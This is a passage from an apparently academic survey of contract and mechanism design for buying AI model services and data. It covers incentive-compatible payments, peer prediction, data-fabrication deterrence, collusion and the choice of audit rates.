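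Inspection can cost as much as the buyer would gain from a better model. In one of the paper's examples, the better model costs 1 and is worth 2 to the buyer, but the rough test is uninformative and an inspection costs 1. The buyer pays 1 to the provider and 1 for the inspection, so it is no better off than with the cheap model, which is worthless.

Saig and colleagues prove that if the rough test and the inspection are independent, a simple contract can induce the provider to use the most expensive model. The contract pays for at most one result of each test. A computer can efficiently find the best contract of this kind, and also the best contract for dependent tests if there are only a few models. In general, even getting within a constant factor of the best contract is computationally intractable.

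When the buyer inspects at random, there is no best contract, because the buyer can always lower its inspection costs further by inspecting less often and promising a larger payment when it does. A best contract does exist if the buyer can't commit to how often it inspects, or if an inspection isn't allowed to increase the payment.

Saig and colleagues tested their approach on 805 prompts and three older OpenAI models. The rough test was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. Inspecting an answer meant asking people to compare it with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and they assumed that a better answer was worth $2 to the buyer. Under the best contract, the buyer pays $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it. The buyer inspects short answers and pays $0.47 for those that people prefer. The provider then chooses GPT-4o, the most expensive model, and the buyer gains $1.00 per answer,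 14 percent more than under the best contract without this flexibility.

In a second experiment, the buyer could run two software tests and then eight more. When tests were cheap, it was best to run the extra eight after two successes. At a higher cost, it was best to run them after two failures, and at a still higher cost, it was best not to run them at all. So inspecting the most suspicious results isn't always the best choice for a buyer.

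### When the buyer can leave at any time

Many buyers can cancel a model service at any time, and Velasevic and colleagues show that this can make both kinds of bonus described above ineffective. If the buyer pays for each success but leaves after the first, the provider receives exactly one bonus, however long that success takes. Using the figures for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, the provider expects to spend $44.31 to reach the first success with Opus and $16.10 with Sonnet, so it prefers Sonnet whatever the size of the bonus. If the buyer pays only for an unbroken run of successes but leaves after the first failure, the buyer never pays, and the provider again runs the cheaper model.

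Their solution compares how well each model explains the results. Let R be the number of times likelier the results are if they come from the cheaper model. Each success multiplies R by 0.50/0.61 = 0.82, and each failure multiplies it by 0.50/0.39 = 1.28. When the buyer leaves, it pays

- a fixed sum B if R is at most 1;
- nothing if R is above 1.

In this example, the provider receives B if at least about 56 percent of the tasks succeed. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research that similarly linked contracts for classifiers to statistical tests, though for a fixed amount of work.

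The main theorem shows that, among contracts that work for every exit rule the buyer might use, this one has the smallest maximum payment. For each exit rule, B must be at least

(the provider's expected saving from the cheaper model) / (the total variation distance between the two models' results),

so the worst exit rule determines B. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any event. For a single task it is q_H − q_L, and the formula gives the same $172.55 as before.

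The contract protects the buyer better than the provider. If there are at most two tasks, a buyer who leaves as soon as it owes nothing will pay only if both succeed, so an honest provider goes unpaid 63 percent of the time. The buyer can limit this risk to 1/K by agreeing to pay whenever R is at most a higher cutoff K, but this requires a larger B. However, if the buyer can leave after one task, K has to stay below 1.28. Otherwise the provider would receive B even after failing that task, and would have no reason to use the better model. The limit on the risk is then at least 78 percent, which gives the provider little protection. Assessing the service once a month instead of after every task would allow a higher cutoff, because a month's results are better evidence of which model is running.

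A buyer who doesn't know the models' success rates can compare the results with a promised rate instead. In the example, this test can reproduce R exactly if the buyer chooses the right weight for each result, and slightly different weights raise the required payment only a little. The buyer still needs to know both models' costs and success rates to calculate B.

Velasevic and colleagues also designed a contract for up to 25 tasks to make Sonnet 4.5 High more profitable than Sonnet 3.7 High. The contract also deterred providers from using any other Claude model on the leaderboard. That was partly luck, because in an artificial example, a similar contract failed to deter providers from using some models that were both worse and more expensive than the one it targeted.

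### When the provider chooses the model and the effort

A provider can also save money by letting a good model think for less time. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, consider a provider who secretly chooses both a model and x, the number of tokens it generates. They assume that quality rises quickly at first and then levels off:

q(x) = Q(1 − e^(−rx)),

where Q is the model's maximum accuracy and r is how quickly it gets there. As in the contract for delegated data collection, the buyer pays a share α of the value of the result. If a token costs c, in units of what a percentage point of accuracy is worth, the provider maximises αQ(1 − e^(−rx)) − cx by choosing

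x = (1/r) × ln(α/τ), with τ = c/(Qr).

If the provider's share α is below τ, the provider generates no data. Above τ, accuracy is Q(1 − τ/α), so the buyer keeps (1 − α) × Q(1 − τ/α), which is highest at α = √τ.

That is the best share for a given model, but the provider also chooses the model. If the weaker model becomes worthwhile at a lower share than the stronger one, there is at most one share above which the provider switches to the stronger model. The buyer therefore has to compare the best share for the weaker model with the best share that is high enough to make the provider switch.

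Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to small open models, adding the tokens that a model uses before it produces any correct answers. On a set of mathematics problems, the formulas predict that a provider will switch from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to a 3-billion-parameter one at a share of 0.367. If the buyer offers 0.14, it gets about 43 percent accuracy from the smaller model and keeps the value of 37 percentage points. If it offers 0.367, it gets about 70 percent accuracy and keeps the value of 45 points, so the larger share is worth paying.

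A simulated provider that learned by trial and error over 2,000 rounds switched at 0.409 instead. For the same pair on MMLU-Pro, a broader set of questions, the predicted switch was at 0.589 and the simulated provider switched at 0.633. A simulated buyer also learned to offer a share close to the predicted one. But Sreenivas and Larson chose most of the larger models' costs so that a switch would occur, so these results support the formulas but don't show what real services would require. In one pairing, the predicted switch was at 1.331, so the provider would stay with the weaker model even if the buyer gave it the entire value of the result.

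### Who accepts the contract

Paying for results influences what a provider does after accepting the order, but it doesn't by itself find the best provider. With the earlier bonus of $172.55, a provider that has only Sonnet 3.7 would earn $78.22 per task, the same as one that runs Opus 4.1, so both would accept. Velasevic and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the buyer already knows which models the provider has, and Cai and colleagues assume that the buyer knows what each source can achieve. The auction of Artola Velasco and colleagues selects a provider and pays for measured quality, but it has to bring back bids on quality to make the selection.

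These contracts also expose providers to bad luck. Saig and colleagues note that a provider may pay for an expensive model and still get a poor evaluation, which can discourage it from using that model. The theorems mostly assume providers care only about average profit. Under the five-task contract for Opus, a provider spends $135 on each order and usually receives nothing. This would hardly affect a large company with thousands of such orders, but a small one with an equally good model could run out of money before its first bonus.

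## Comparing providers with one another when there is no answer key

Most of the contracts that pay for results need a test, such as graded answers or examples the buyer kept secret, but buyers often have neither.

A buyer without an answer key can compare each provider's data with the other providers' data instead. If several clinics measure the same patients honestly, their readings will be related, and a clinic that invents its readings doesn't know what the others will deliver. Cai and colleagues used this idea to pay each source according to a prediction from the others' data, but their sources could only choose how hard to work. The methods below let providers submit any data they like.

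### Why paying for agreement is not enough

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005. It sets each person's payment by comparing their report with other people's reports, without checking any of them against the truth.

Suppose two labelling companies check the same chatbot answers for factual errors. One answer in ten contains an error, and each company judges 80 percent of answers correctly, independently of the other. Their judgements combine as follows.

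| | Second company sees no error | Second company sees an error |
|---|---|---|
| First company sees no error | 58% | 16% |
| First company sees an error | 16% | 10% |

If the buyer pays whenever the two reports agree, a company that sees an error has a reason to report none. The first company sees an error in 26 percent of answers: the second sees no error in 16 percent and also sees one in 10 percent, so a report of "no error" is more likely to match. The buyer would then lose the error reports, which are the ones it needs most.

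The buyer can remedy this by paying more for agreement that would be unlikely by chance. If the companies' judgements were unrelated, both would report an error in 0.26 × 0.26 = 6.8 percent of cases. They do so in 10 percent, or 1.48 times as often. The buyer could pay 100 times the natural logarithm of this ratio, in cents.

| Reports | How often | How often if unrelated | Payment to each |
|---|---|---|---|
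| Both say "no error" | 58% | 54.8% | 5.7 cents |
| Only the first says "error" | 16% | 19.2% | −18.4 cents |
| Only the second says "error" | 16% | 19.2% | −18.4 cents |
| Both say "error" | 10% | 6.8% | 39.2 cents |

A company that sees an error now expects to earn 3.7 cents if it reports the error and to lose 3.6 cents if it doesn't. A company that sees no error expects to earn 0.5 cents if it says so and to lose 6.0 cents if it reports one anyway. Each company therefore does best to be honest if the other is. When both are honest, the average payment is 1.35 cents, which is 100 times the mutual information between their judgements, a measure of how much one company's judgement reveals about the other's.

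### Paying for mutual information

Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, apply this rule to whole datasets. Let θ be the unknown quantity that the buyer wants to learn, and p(θ) what everyone believes about it beforehand. A provider's dataset, D, changes this belief to p(θ | D), and the data from all the other providers, D′, changes it to p(θ | D′). The provider's score is

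ln( the sum over θ of p(θ | D) × p(θ | D′) / p(θ) ).

The score is high when both datasets support the same values of θ, especially values that seemed unlikely beforehand. On average, it equals the mutual information between the provider's report and the others' reports. Altering a dataset cannot make it more informative about something else (a theorem called the data processing inequality), so tampering cannot raise a provider's expected score if the others are honest.

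Suppose a classifier is either good or bad, and both are equally likely. One provider's data makes the buyer 90 percent sure that the classifier is good. The other provider's data will make the buyer 80 percent sure one way or the other, and will point to "good" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The first provider could try to look more certain by submitting every data point twice, which would raise the apparent probability that the classifier is good from 90 to 98.8 percent.

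| What the first provider submits | Score if the other data says "good" | Score if it says "bad" | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its real data | 0.392 | −0.654 | 0.120 |
| Its real data twice | 0.461 | −0.880 | 0.112 |
| Data that reveals nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Duplicating the data wins a little more when the other data agrees, but loses too much when it doesn't.

The result requires three assumptions. The datasets must be independent once θ is known. The buyer must know the prior p(θ) and be able to work out what each dataset implies about θ. The buyer must also verify the providers' identities, so that nobody can submit several datasets and collect several payments.

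Under these assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium, but it may be a weak one, in which a provider loses nothing by lying. A flat payment also makes honesty a weak equilibrium. Chen, Shen and Zheng therefore also look for conditions under which a provider strictly loses by submitting data that leads to a different belief about θ. If θ has n possible values and each produces different data, the other providers need to supply at least n − 1 data points. For a classifier that is either good or bad, one data point is enough.

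The raw scores can be negative, so the buyer rescales them to fit its budget. With a budget of B for n providers, a provider whose score is s receives

(B/n) × (s − L)/(R − L),

where L and R are the lowest and highest possible scores. In the example, L is −0.92 and R is 0.47. If B/n is $100, the honest provider expects about $75 and one that submits worthless data gets $66. Nobody ever owes the buyer money, but most of the payment no longer depends on quality. Chen, Shen and Zheng acknowledge that someone without any data can make a profit by sending fake data, and a larger one by opening several accounts.

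They also leave open whether more accurate data earns more. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* builds on the same measure and offers the first mechanism proved to combine truthfulness with fairness, where fairness means rewarding participants in line with what they contribute.

### Comparing the datasets directly

Few buyers could write down a prior for photographs or text. Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, start instead from a standard statistical test of whether two sets of numbers come from the same source. Let F_X(z) be the share of dataset X that is at or below z. If X has n data points and Y has k, the Cramér–von Mises statistic is

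nk/(n + k)² × the sum of (F_X(z) − F_Y(z))² over all n + k data points z.

Suppose one clinic reports readings of 118 and 122, and another reports 120 and 126. The clinics' shares of readings at or below a given value differ by one half at 118 and at 122, and are equal at 120 and at 126. The statistic is 4/16 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.125. It would be zero for identical datasets.

A buyer can't simply deduct this distance from the payment, because a provider could shorten the distance with invented data. For example, a provider might have two yes-or-no answers, both "yes". If it considered every share of "yes" answers equally likely beforehand, its best guess for the others' share is 3/4. Adding one invented "no" lowers its own share from 1 to 2/3, which is much closer to the 3/4 it expects the others to report.

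Clinton and colleagues remove this temptation by having the buyer make the best guess on the provider's behalf:

1. The buyer picks one data point, T, at random from the other providers' data.
2. It computes the share of their remaining data that is at or below T.
3. It predicts this share from T and the data that the provider submitted, using a prior.
4. The provider's loss is the squared difference between the share and the prediction. A smaller loss earns a larger reward.

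In the yes-or-no example, the buyer would itself turn two "yes" answers into a guess of 3/4. If the provider added an invented "no", the buyer's guess would fall to 3/5, which is worse. Honesty is an exact equilibrium for any prior, and an honest provider strictly gains by submitting more data unless more data could teach the buyer nothing. For continuous data, the expected honest loss is at most

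(1/6) × (1/n + 1/N),

where n is the number of data points from the provider and N is the number left for comparison. If N is 10,000, increasing n from 100 to 1,000 lowers this limit from 0.0017 to 0.0002.

For images or text, the buyer first converts each item into a list of numbers, called features, usually with a neural network. The buyer then computes the loss for each feature and averages the results.

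A second version needs no prior. The buyer predicts the share from the provider's own data, supplemented with w data points borrowed from the other providers. Honesty is then only an approximate equilibrium, in which lying can reduce the expected loss by at most

(1/4) × (1/(n + w) + 1/N).

Borrowing makes this limit smaller but dilutes the provider's own data. Suppose a provider has 500 sentences and the others have 49,500. Without borrowing, the limit is about 0.0005. If the buyer borrows enough sentences to make both sides of the comparison equal in size, the limit falls to 0.00002, but the provider's sentences make up only 2 percent of the data behind the prediction.

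Clinton and colleagues first tested the version with a prior on simulated data. With yes-or-no data, fabrication always increased the loss under their method. Each of three standard measures, including the plain Cramér–von Mises statistic, rewarded at least one kind of fabrication. With normally distributed data, only one of the three measures rewarded any fabrication.

They then tested the version without a prior on questions from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, and on photographs of flowers. One provider doubled its dataset with items from a small language model or image generator, while the others submitted real data.

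| Real items from the provider | Loss if honest | Loss with as many fakes added |
|---|---|---|
| 500 sentences | 0.0003 | 0.0011 |
| 2,500 sentences | 0.00003 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 images | 0.0002 | 0.0032 |

The standard measures also gave the honest provider a smaller loss in these tests, so the experiments don't show that the new method catches more fakes. Its advantage is a proven limit on how much a provider could reduce its loss by lying, but for small datasets that limit can be too loose to be of much use. For 500 sentences without borrowed data, the limit is 0.0005, which is larger than the honest provider's entire loss. The buyer also has to choose the features, and no choice works best for every kind of data.

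### Sharing data without money

Organisations sometimes need the same data and could collect it together. *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) studies participants who each want to estimate the same mean from normally distributed data. Each participant both provides and uses data, and no money changes hands.

Suppose 25 clinics take readings that have noise v = 100 and cost 0.01 each, and each clinic's loss is its mean squared error plus what it spends on readings. A clinic working alone would minimize its loss by taking 100 readings, for a loss of 1 + 1 = 2. If all 25 shared their data, each would need only 20 readings, and its loss would fall to 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. But a clinic that took no readings and used the other clinics' 480 would have a loss of only 0.21.

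Requiring every clinic to contribute 20 readings doesn't solve this problem. A clinic could invent 20 readings, receive everyone else's data and leave the fake readings out of the analysis.

In the scheme of Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, each clinic receives 20 of the others' readings unchanged and the remaining 460 with random noise added. The variance of this noise is proportional to the squared difference between the mean the clinic reported and the mean of the 20 clean readings. A clinic that invents data, or collects too little, is likely to report a mean further from that of the clean readings and so receives noisier data in return. Each clinic then estimates the mean from all the data it has, giving less weight to the noisy readings.

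Taking 20 readings and reporting them honestly is an equilibrium. No clinic does worse than it would alone, and the total cost is at most twice the ideal, or an average of at most 0.8 per clinic here. If the data isn't normally distributed but has limited variance, honesty is still an approximate equilibrium, and the approximation improves as the number of participants grows.

There are other equilibria. If every clinic adds 7 to its readings and subtracts 7 from its final estimate, they all do just as well as before. This doesn't harm the clinics, but an outsider who bought the pooled readings would get an answer that was 7 too high.

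### A market in which two providers collect everything

In *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2026), a broker buys data from providers and sells it to buyers who want to estimate a mean. Everyone's data is equally noisy, and the broker knows v and each provider's cost. The broker asks the cheapest provider for all but one of the data points and the second cheapest for the last one. Getting all the data from the cheapest provider would save the most money, but the broker could then never detect an invented dataset.

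Each of the two providers receives

a base payment − d × (the difference between the two providers' means)².

To see how this works for the cheapest provider, let n be the number of readings that the broker wants from it. If it takes k readings instead, the expected squared difference is v/k + v, where the second part comes from the other provider's single reading. As in the contract of Cai and colleagues, the provider can influence only its own part, so it chooses k to minimise

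ck + d × v/k.

This is lowest at k = √(dv/c), so the broker sets d = cn²/v to make k = n the best choice. A noisier comparison would not change the result, so a single reading from the second provider is enough.

Suppose a clinic has v = 10 and c = 0.12, and the broker wants 200 readings from it. Then d = 480. With 200 readings, the clinic spends 24 and expects to lose another 24 from its own errors, for a total of 48. The total would be 60 with either 100 readings (12 + 48) or 400 readings (48 + 12).

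Inventing readings doesn't help either, because the clinic doesn't know the true mean. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy judge each strategy by its expected profit at the worst possible value of the mean, and prove that honest collection is an equilibrium by this standard. Buyers pay less when the two providers disagree, so the broker's income always equals what it pays out.

The provider bears a lot of risk, though. In the example, the average deduction is 480 × (10/200 + 10) = 4,824. The base payment includes the same amount, so the two cancel out on average. But the single comparison reading varies so much that, before receiving its share of the profit, the clinic would owe money about a third of the time, despite having done work costing 24. If the second clinic took 50 readings, the average deduction would fall to 120. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy allow payments in both directions and note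 that several providers with the same lowest cost could divide the work evenly to reduce the swings in payment. They leave unknown costs for future work, so their contract does not replace an auction.

### Why honesty cannot be a dominant strategy here

The same paper proves two limits on what any contract in this market can achieve.

No contract can make collecting data a dominant strategy. If every other provider collects nothing and submits invented numbers, none of the broker's information depends on the true mean. A provider who would be paid for 200 real readings could then draw 200 numbers from a normal distribution with any mean, and its worst-case expected payment would be just as high. It would also save the cost of collection, so collecting is not its best response in this case and a dominant strategy can't involve any collection.

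The second result is that no other contract can do better than Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy's in an honest equilibrium. By the first argument, a provider never collects data if nobody else does, so at least two must collect some in any equilibrium with honest data. The cheapest way to arrange this is to buy one data point from the second-cheapest provider and the rest from the cheapest. Compared with the ideal, the market loses at least the difference between their costs per sample. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy's contract loses exactly this much, which is only 0.03 if the second clinic's cost is 0.15.

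These results don't contradict the auctions of Hu and colleagues and of Artola Velasco and colleagues, in which honesty is a dominant strategy. Both auctions assume a test that works even if every provider is lying, and the providers in Hu and colleagues' auction don't invent their samples. Cai and colleagues compare sources with one another, but honesty is still a dominant strategy because their sources can't fabricate data.

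The result in the broker's market would change if the broker took one reading itself and kept it secret. The broker could then use that reading in place of the second provider's data, and the first provider would do best to collect and report honestly whatever the other providers did.

### Pooled data when only the owner knows its quality

Members of a data pool can also differ in the quality of their data. A pool might ask its members how good their data is and then apply the rules that would be best if the answers were true. According to *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning*, either nobody joins such a pool or the only member left is the one with the worst data, much as in Akerlof's market.

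The paper offers two fixes. The pool can use Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, which generalise Vickrey's rule by basing each member's payment on its effect on the others. If the pool can't use money, it can use a check that is right with high probability, which makes it likely that the best arrangement, with everyone taking part, is one of the equilibria.

Alaei, Daei Naby and Makhdoumi (2025) prove in *Incentivizing Data Collaboration* that a platform seeking both accuracy and revenue should set a separate quality threshold and price for each participant. A participant receives the estimate from the pooled data only if its reported quality is above its threshold. The price it pays depends on how relevant the other participants' data is to its own task. Together, the thresholds and prices make it worthwhile for participants to report honestly.

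Alaei and colleagues also let participants improve their data before joining. Under the optimal rules, each participant has more reason to make an effort when the others do, which reduces free-riding. But the rules can produce several equilibria, with different levels of effort.

### When providers agree on something worthless

All the equilibrium results for comparing datasets assume that the other providers are honest. If they aren't, the same payments can reward dishonesty. In the chatbot example, suppose both companies stop reading the answers and always report an error. Each receives 39.2 cents per answer, 29 times the honest average. Neither would want to change, since a report of "no error" would cost it 18.4 cents. This is an uninformative equilibrium, because the buyer learns nothing from the reports.

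The broker's market has the same weakness. If both clinics invent readings with a mean of 120, the deduction disappears. The cheaper clinic then receives at least 4,848, at the buyers' expense, for readings that would have cost it 24 to collect.

The buyer can often protect itself against companies that give the same report every time by comparing their reports across tasks. For example, it could pay a company $1 when its report on an answer matches the other company's report on the same answer, and deduct $1 when that report matches the other company's report on a different answer.

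- Two honest companies match on 68 percent of the same answers and 61.5 percent of different ones, so each earns 6.5 cents on average.
- Two companies that always say "error" match every time in both comparisons, so they earn nothing.

Chen, Shen and Zheng use a similar idea for buyers who collect new data every day. The buyer compares a provider's data with the others' data from the same day and the next day. Providers gain nothing by repeatedly sending the same datasets, and payments stay within fixed limits for any distribution of data. The drawbacks are that the buyer needs many similar tasks and providers wait a day for payment.

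Collusion is harder to prevent because providers can agree on reports that vary from answer to answer. Two companies could agree to report an error in every even-numbered answer and none in the others. Their reports would always match when they covered the same answer, but only about half the time when they covered different answers, so each company would earn 50 cents without reading anything. The buyer can't distinguish this scheme from excellent work using the reports alone.

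One defence is to hire more companies and choose each comparison partner at random after the reports are in. With ten honest companies, each still earns 6.5 cents. If two of the ten use the code instead, they face each other only one time in nine and earn nothing against an honest company, so their average falls to 5.6 cents. That removes the gain in payments, but the pair still saves the cost of reading the answers, so the buyer may have to scale up the payments. The buyer also has to pay ten companies to label the same answers. If four companies join the scheme, each averages 16.7 cents. A single owner with four accounts could do the same, which is one reason verified identities matter.

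### Shared errors and honest disagreement

Providers can agree on a falsehood without planning to. If both labelling companies use the same language model to judge the answers, they agree on every answer, including the 20 percent that the model misjudges. Each then earns 38.5 cents under the rule that compares different tasks, about six times as much as if their staff had judged independently with the same accuracy, even though the buyer gets only one opinion on each answer instead of two.

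This breaks the assumption that only θ links the datasets. Chen, Shen and Zheng advise the buyer either to include every shared influence in θ or to remove the parts of the data that cause the extra correlation. For example, if some clinics use a brand of monitor that reads 10 points too high, the buyer could treat the brand's error as another unknown in θ. The buyer would need to know which clinics use that brand and have readings from other monitors to separate the error from the patients' true blood pressure.

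Comparing providers can also penalize an honest one whose data come from a different population. Suppose the cheaper clinic in the broker's market treats younger patients, whose blood pressure averages 5 points lower than that of the other clinic's patients. The cheaper clinic should expect an additional deduction of 480 × 5² = 12,000 for reporting what it measured. If it knew about the difference, it would do better to add 5 to every reading, and the buyer would never learn that the groups differ. Clinton and colleagues' method likewise assumes that all providers draw from the same distribution.

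A buyer can allow for known differences between providers. In one of Chen, Shen and Zheng's examples, θ describes how an outcome depends on certain characteristics, such as how blood pressure depends on age. The buyer can then compare clinics whose patients differ in age, if the same relationship holds for all of them. If the assumed relationship is wrong, honest clinics may lose money again.

Clinton, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider participants who want to estimate several means and have different costs for sampling each one. They can specialise in what they measure cheaply and exchange the results, but the more they specialise, the fewer of them measure the same thing. If only one of the clinics treats children, the buyer has no other readings to compare with that clinic's to check whether they are genuine. It has to find a second clinic that treats children or take some readings itself.

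## How much checking is enough, and how large must the penalty be?

A buyer who can't rely on comparing providers has to check deliveries itself or pay an outsider to do it. Checks cost money, so the buyer wants to run only as many as it needs to make lying unprofitable.

### When lying stops paying

Suppose a false quality report would earn a provider an extra g. The buyer checks each delivery with probability a, and a check exposes a lie with probability d. If the lie comes out, the provider loses g and also pays a fine, F. Its expected gain from lying is therefore

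(1 − ad) × g − ad × F,

which is zero or less if

a × d × (g + F) ≥ g.

With g = 100, F = 400 and d = 0.8, the buyer has to check at least 100/(0.8 × 500), or 25 percent, of deliveries.

| Fine (F) | Share to check if d = 0.8 | Share to check if d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No share is enough | 100% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 400 | 25% | 20% |
| 9,900 | 1.25% | 1% |

Without a fine, providers can profit from lying unless the buyer checks every delivery and catches every lie. If checks miss one lie in five, the fine must be at least 25 to deter lying, even if the buyer checks every delivery.

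F stands for everything a liar loses beyond the gain from the lie, whether or not that loss is a legal fine. In the data auction of Hu and colleagues, for example, a provider forfeits its payment when its contract is void.

The table suggests that a buyer should set an enormous fine and hardly check at all. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) analyses law enforcement in these terms. A person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and effort elsewhere. Catching more offenders takes more police and court time, so raising the fine is much cheaper. But Becker also mentions a common view among people with experience of the courts, that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. People who enjoy risk would behave this way, but a cautious provider would respond more to the size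 of the fine.

Large fines are also hard on honest providers if checks make mistakes. If a check wrongly fails an honest delivery with probability w, the honest provider expects to lose awF, and the condition becomes

a × (d × (g + F) − w × F) ≥ g.

With w = 0.05 and a fine of 400, the buyer has to check 26.3 percent of deliveries, and an honest provider expects to lose 5.3 per delivery. With a fine of 9,900, the buyer has to check only 1.3 percent, and the expected loss is 6.6. These losses are similar, but with the larger fine an honest provider pays 9,900 about once in 1,500 deliveries instead of 400 about once in 76.

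### How many items to test

If each answer from a model is either right or wrong, the buyer can work out how often a test will make mistakes. In the model of Li and colleagues, the buyer tries the delivered model on m examples of its own and accepts it if at least h answers are right. A model with accuracy q passes with probability

the sum, for i from h to m, of (m choose i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)^(m − i),

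where "m choose i" is the number of ways to pick i items out of m. The formula assumes that the items are independent of one another.

Suppose a provider has promised 90 percent accuracy but could deliver a model with 80 percent.

| Items tested | Right answers needed | 90% model passes | 80% model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 86.7% | 41.1% |
| 100 | 80 | 99.9% | 56.0% |
| 100 | 85 | 96.0% | 12.9% |
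| 100 | 90 | 58.3% | 0.6% |
| 400 | 340 | 99.9% | 0.6% |

If a 100-item test required the promised 90 right answers, the honest provider would fail 42 percent of the time. Lowering the threshold to 85 reduces that to 4 percent and still catches the weaker model in 87 percent of tests. Reducing both kinds of mistake at once requires a larger test.

For a 5 percent chance of either mistake, the buyer needs about

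m = (1.645 × (√(q_H(1 − q_H)) + √(q_L(1 − q_L))) / (q_H − q_L))²

items, where q_H is the promised accuracy and q_L is the accuracy of the weaker model. That comes to 133 items for telling 90 percent from 80, but about 2,640 for telling 90 percent from 88.

A buyer also has to choose between testing many deliveries briefly and testing a few thoroughly. The next table applies the deterrence condition, with g = 100 and F = 400, to the three tests that require 85 percent of answers to be correct.

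| Items per test | Deliveries to test | Items used per delivery, on average | Honest provider's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41% | 8 | 22.1 |
| 100 | 24% | 24 | 3.8 |
| 400 | 20% | 81 | under 0.1 |

The short test needs the fewest items overall, but it shifts much of the cost of deterrence to honest providers.

### Choosing whom to check

The buyer can check some reports with higher probability than others. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification*, studied contracts in which one side knows the outcome and the other has to pay to verify it. His analysis offers an explanation for why many loans require the borrower to repay a fixed sum and have the lender examine the borrower's finances only if it reports that it can't pay. The lender checks bad reports because a borrower gains by claiming to have done badly. A data buyer should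 instead concentrate on good reports, since a provider gains by claiming high quality.

*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies an organisation with a single grant or job to give away. Every applicant wants it, and each applicant alone knows how much the organisation would gain by choosing them. The organisation can't charge for the grant or job, but it can pay to learn the truth about an applicant. A data buyer with one order to place at a fixed fee is in much the same position.

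The best rule provably favours one applicant. The organisation subtracts the cost of checking each applicant from the value that applicant reports. If the result is below a certain threshold for everyone except the favoured applicant, the favoured applicant wins without a check. Otherwise, the organisation checks the applicant with the highest result, who wins if the report is true.

Suppose a buyer has two providers, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and a check costs 8. The favoured provider is worth 50 on average. The buyer should give it the order unchecked unless its rival reports more than t*, where

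50 = (the average of the larger of t and t*) − 8

and t is the favoured provider's value. This gives t* = 40, so the buyer runs a check 60 percent of the time. It gains 60.8 on average, compared with 58.7 if it always checked the higher report and 50 if it never checked. If a check cost 32, t* would rise to 80 and the buyer would check only 20 percent of the time.

Under this rule, no provider gains by lying, even if it knows what its rivals have reported. *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) gives a simpler proof that a threshold rule is best. It also shows that, in this setting, rules that make honesty a provider's best choice only on average are equivalent to rules that make it the best choice whatever its rivals report.

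The buyer in this model can refuse a liar the whole order. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies an organisation that learns the winner's true value, at no cost, only after awarding the prize, and can take back only part of it. For example, a funder might discover that a project was poor after the recipient had spent most of the money.

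If the funder always chose the applicant with the highest report, everyone would claim the maximum. Suppose the funder can take back 75 percent of the prize from a winner who lied. A liar who wins then keeps 25 percent, so the weakest applicant will be honest only if its chance of winning is at least a quarter of the strongest applicant's chance. The funder therefore has to choose weak applicants fairly often.

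With many applicants, the best rule is to shortlist everyone who reports a value above a threshold, add some of the others at random, and draw the winner by lot. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the threshold is 66.7. With ten applicants, each one above the threshold has a 20 percent chance of winning and each one below it has a 5 percent chance. The winner is worth 66.7 on average, however many applicants there are, provided there are at least three. A funder who could see the values of ten applicants would get 90.9 on average.

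More bidders normally help a buyer in an auction, but here the cap on the penalty limits how much the buyer can gain from them. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk note that their model would be equivalent to that of Ben-Porath and colleagues if the funder could recover the whole prize with certainty and had to pay for checks, so the two models don't differ because of when the check happens.

### A cutoff for audits

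In these two models, only one applicant can win. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, ask how to reward many people who report their own competence. Their main example is a home exam. Students report their own scores, and the teacher can call some of them in to repeat the exam under supervision. Each student has a competence, t, between 0 and 1, and wants the highest possible grade. The teacher wants to give each student a grade of t, subject to three requirements:

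- honesty is a dominant strategy;
- an honest student never receives a grade below t, even if other students lie;
- no grade is lower than −ξ.

If ξ = 0, the teacher can take away a liar's grade but can't punish the liar further, which is the strictest form of limited liability.

In their solution, the teacher sets a cutoff, γ. A student who reports γ or less receives γ without an audit. The teacher audits a student who reports a higher value, t, with probability

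(t − γ) / (t + ξ).

The student receives t if there is no audit or if the audit confirms the report, and −ξ if it doesn't.

Assume for now that audits are always right. A student who falsely reports a t above γ then expects

t − (t + ξ) × (t − γ)/(t + ξ) = t − (t − γ) = γ,

because an audit reduces the grade by t + ξ, from t to −ξ. A false report of γ or less also earns γ. No lie can therefore earn more than γ, while an honest student receives γ or t, whichever is higher. Honesty is a dominant strategy.

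This is the earlier deterrence condition with a separate audit rate for each report. A student gains g = t − γ by lying, and getting caught reduces the student's payoff from γ to −ξ, so F = γ + ξ.

| Reported competence | γ = 0, ξ = 0 | γ = 0.6, ξ = 0 | γ = 0.6, ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 14% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 33% | 16% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 40% | 20% |

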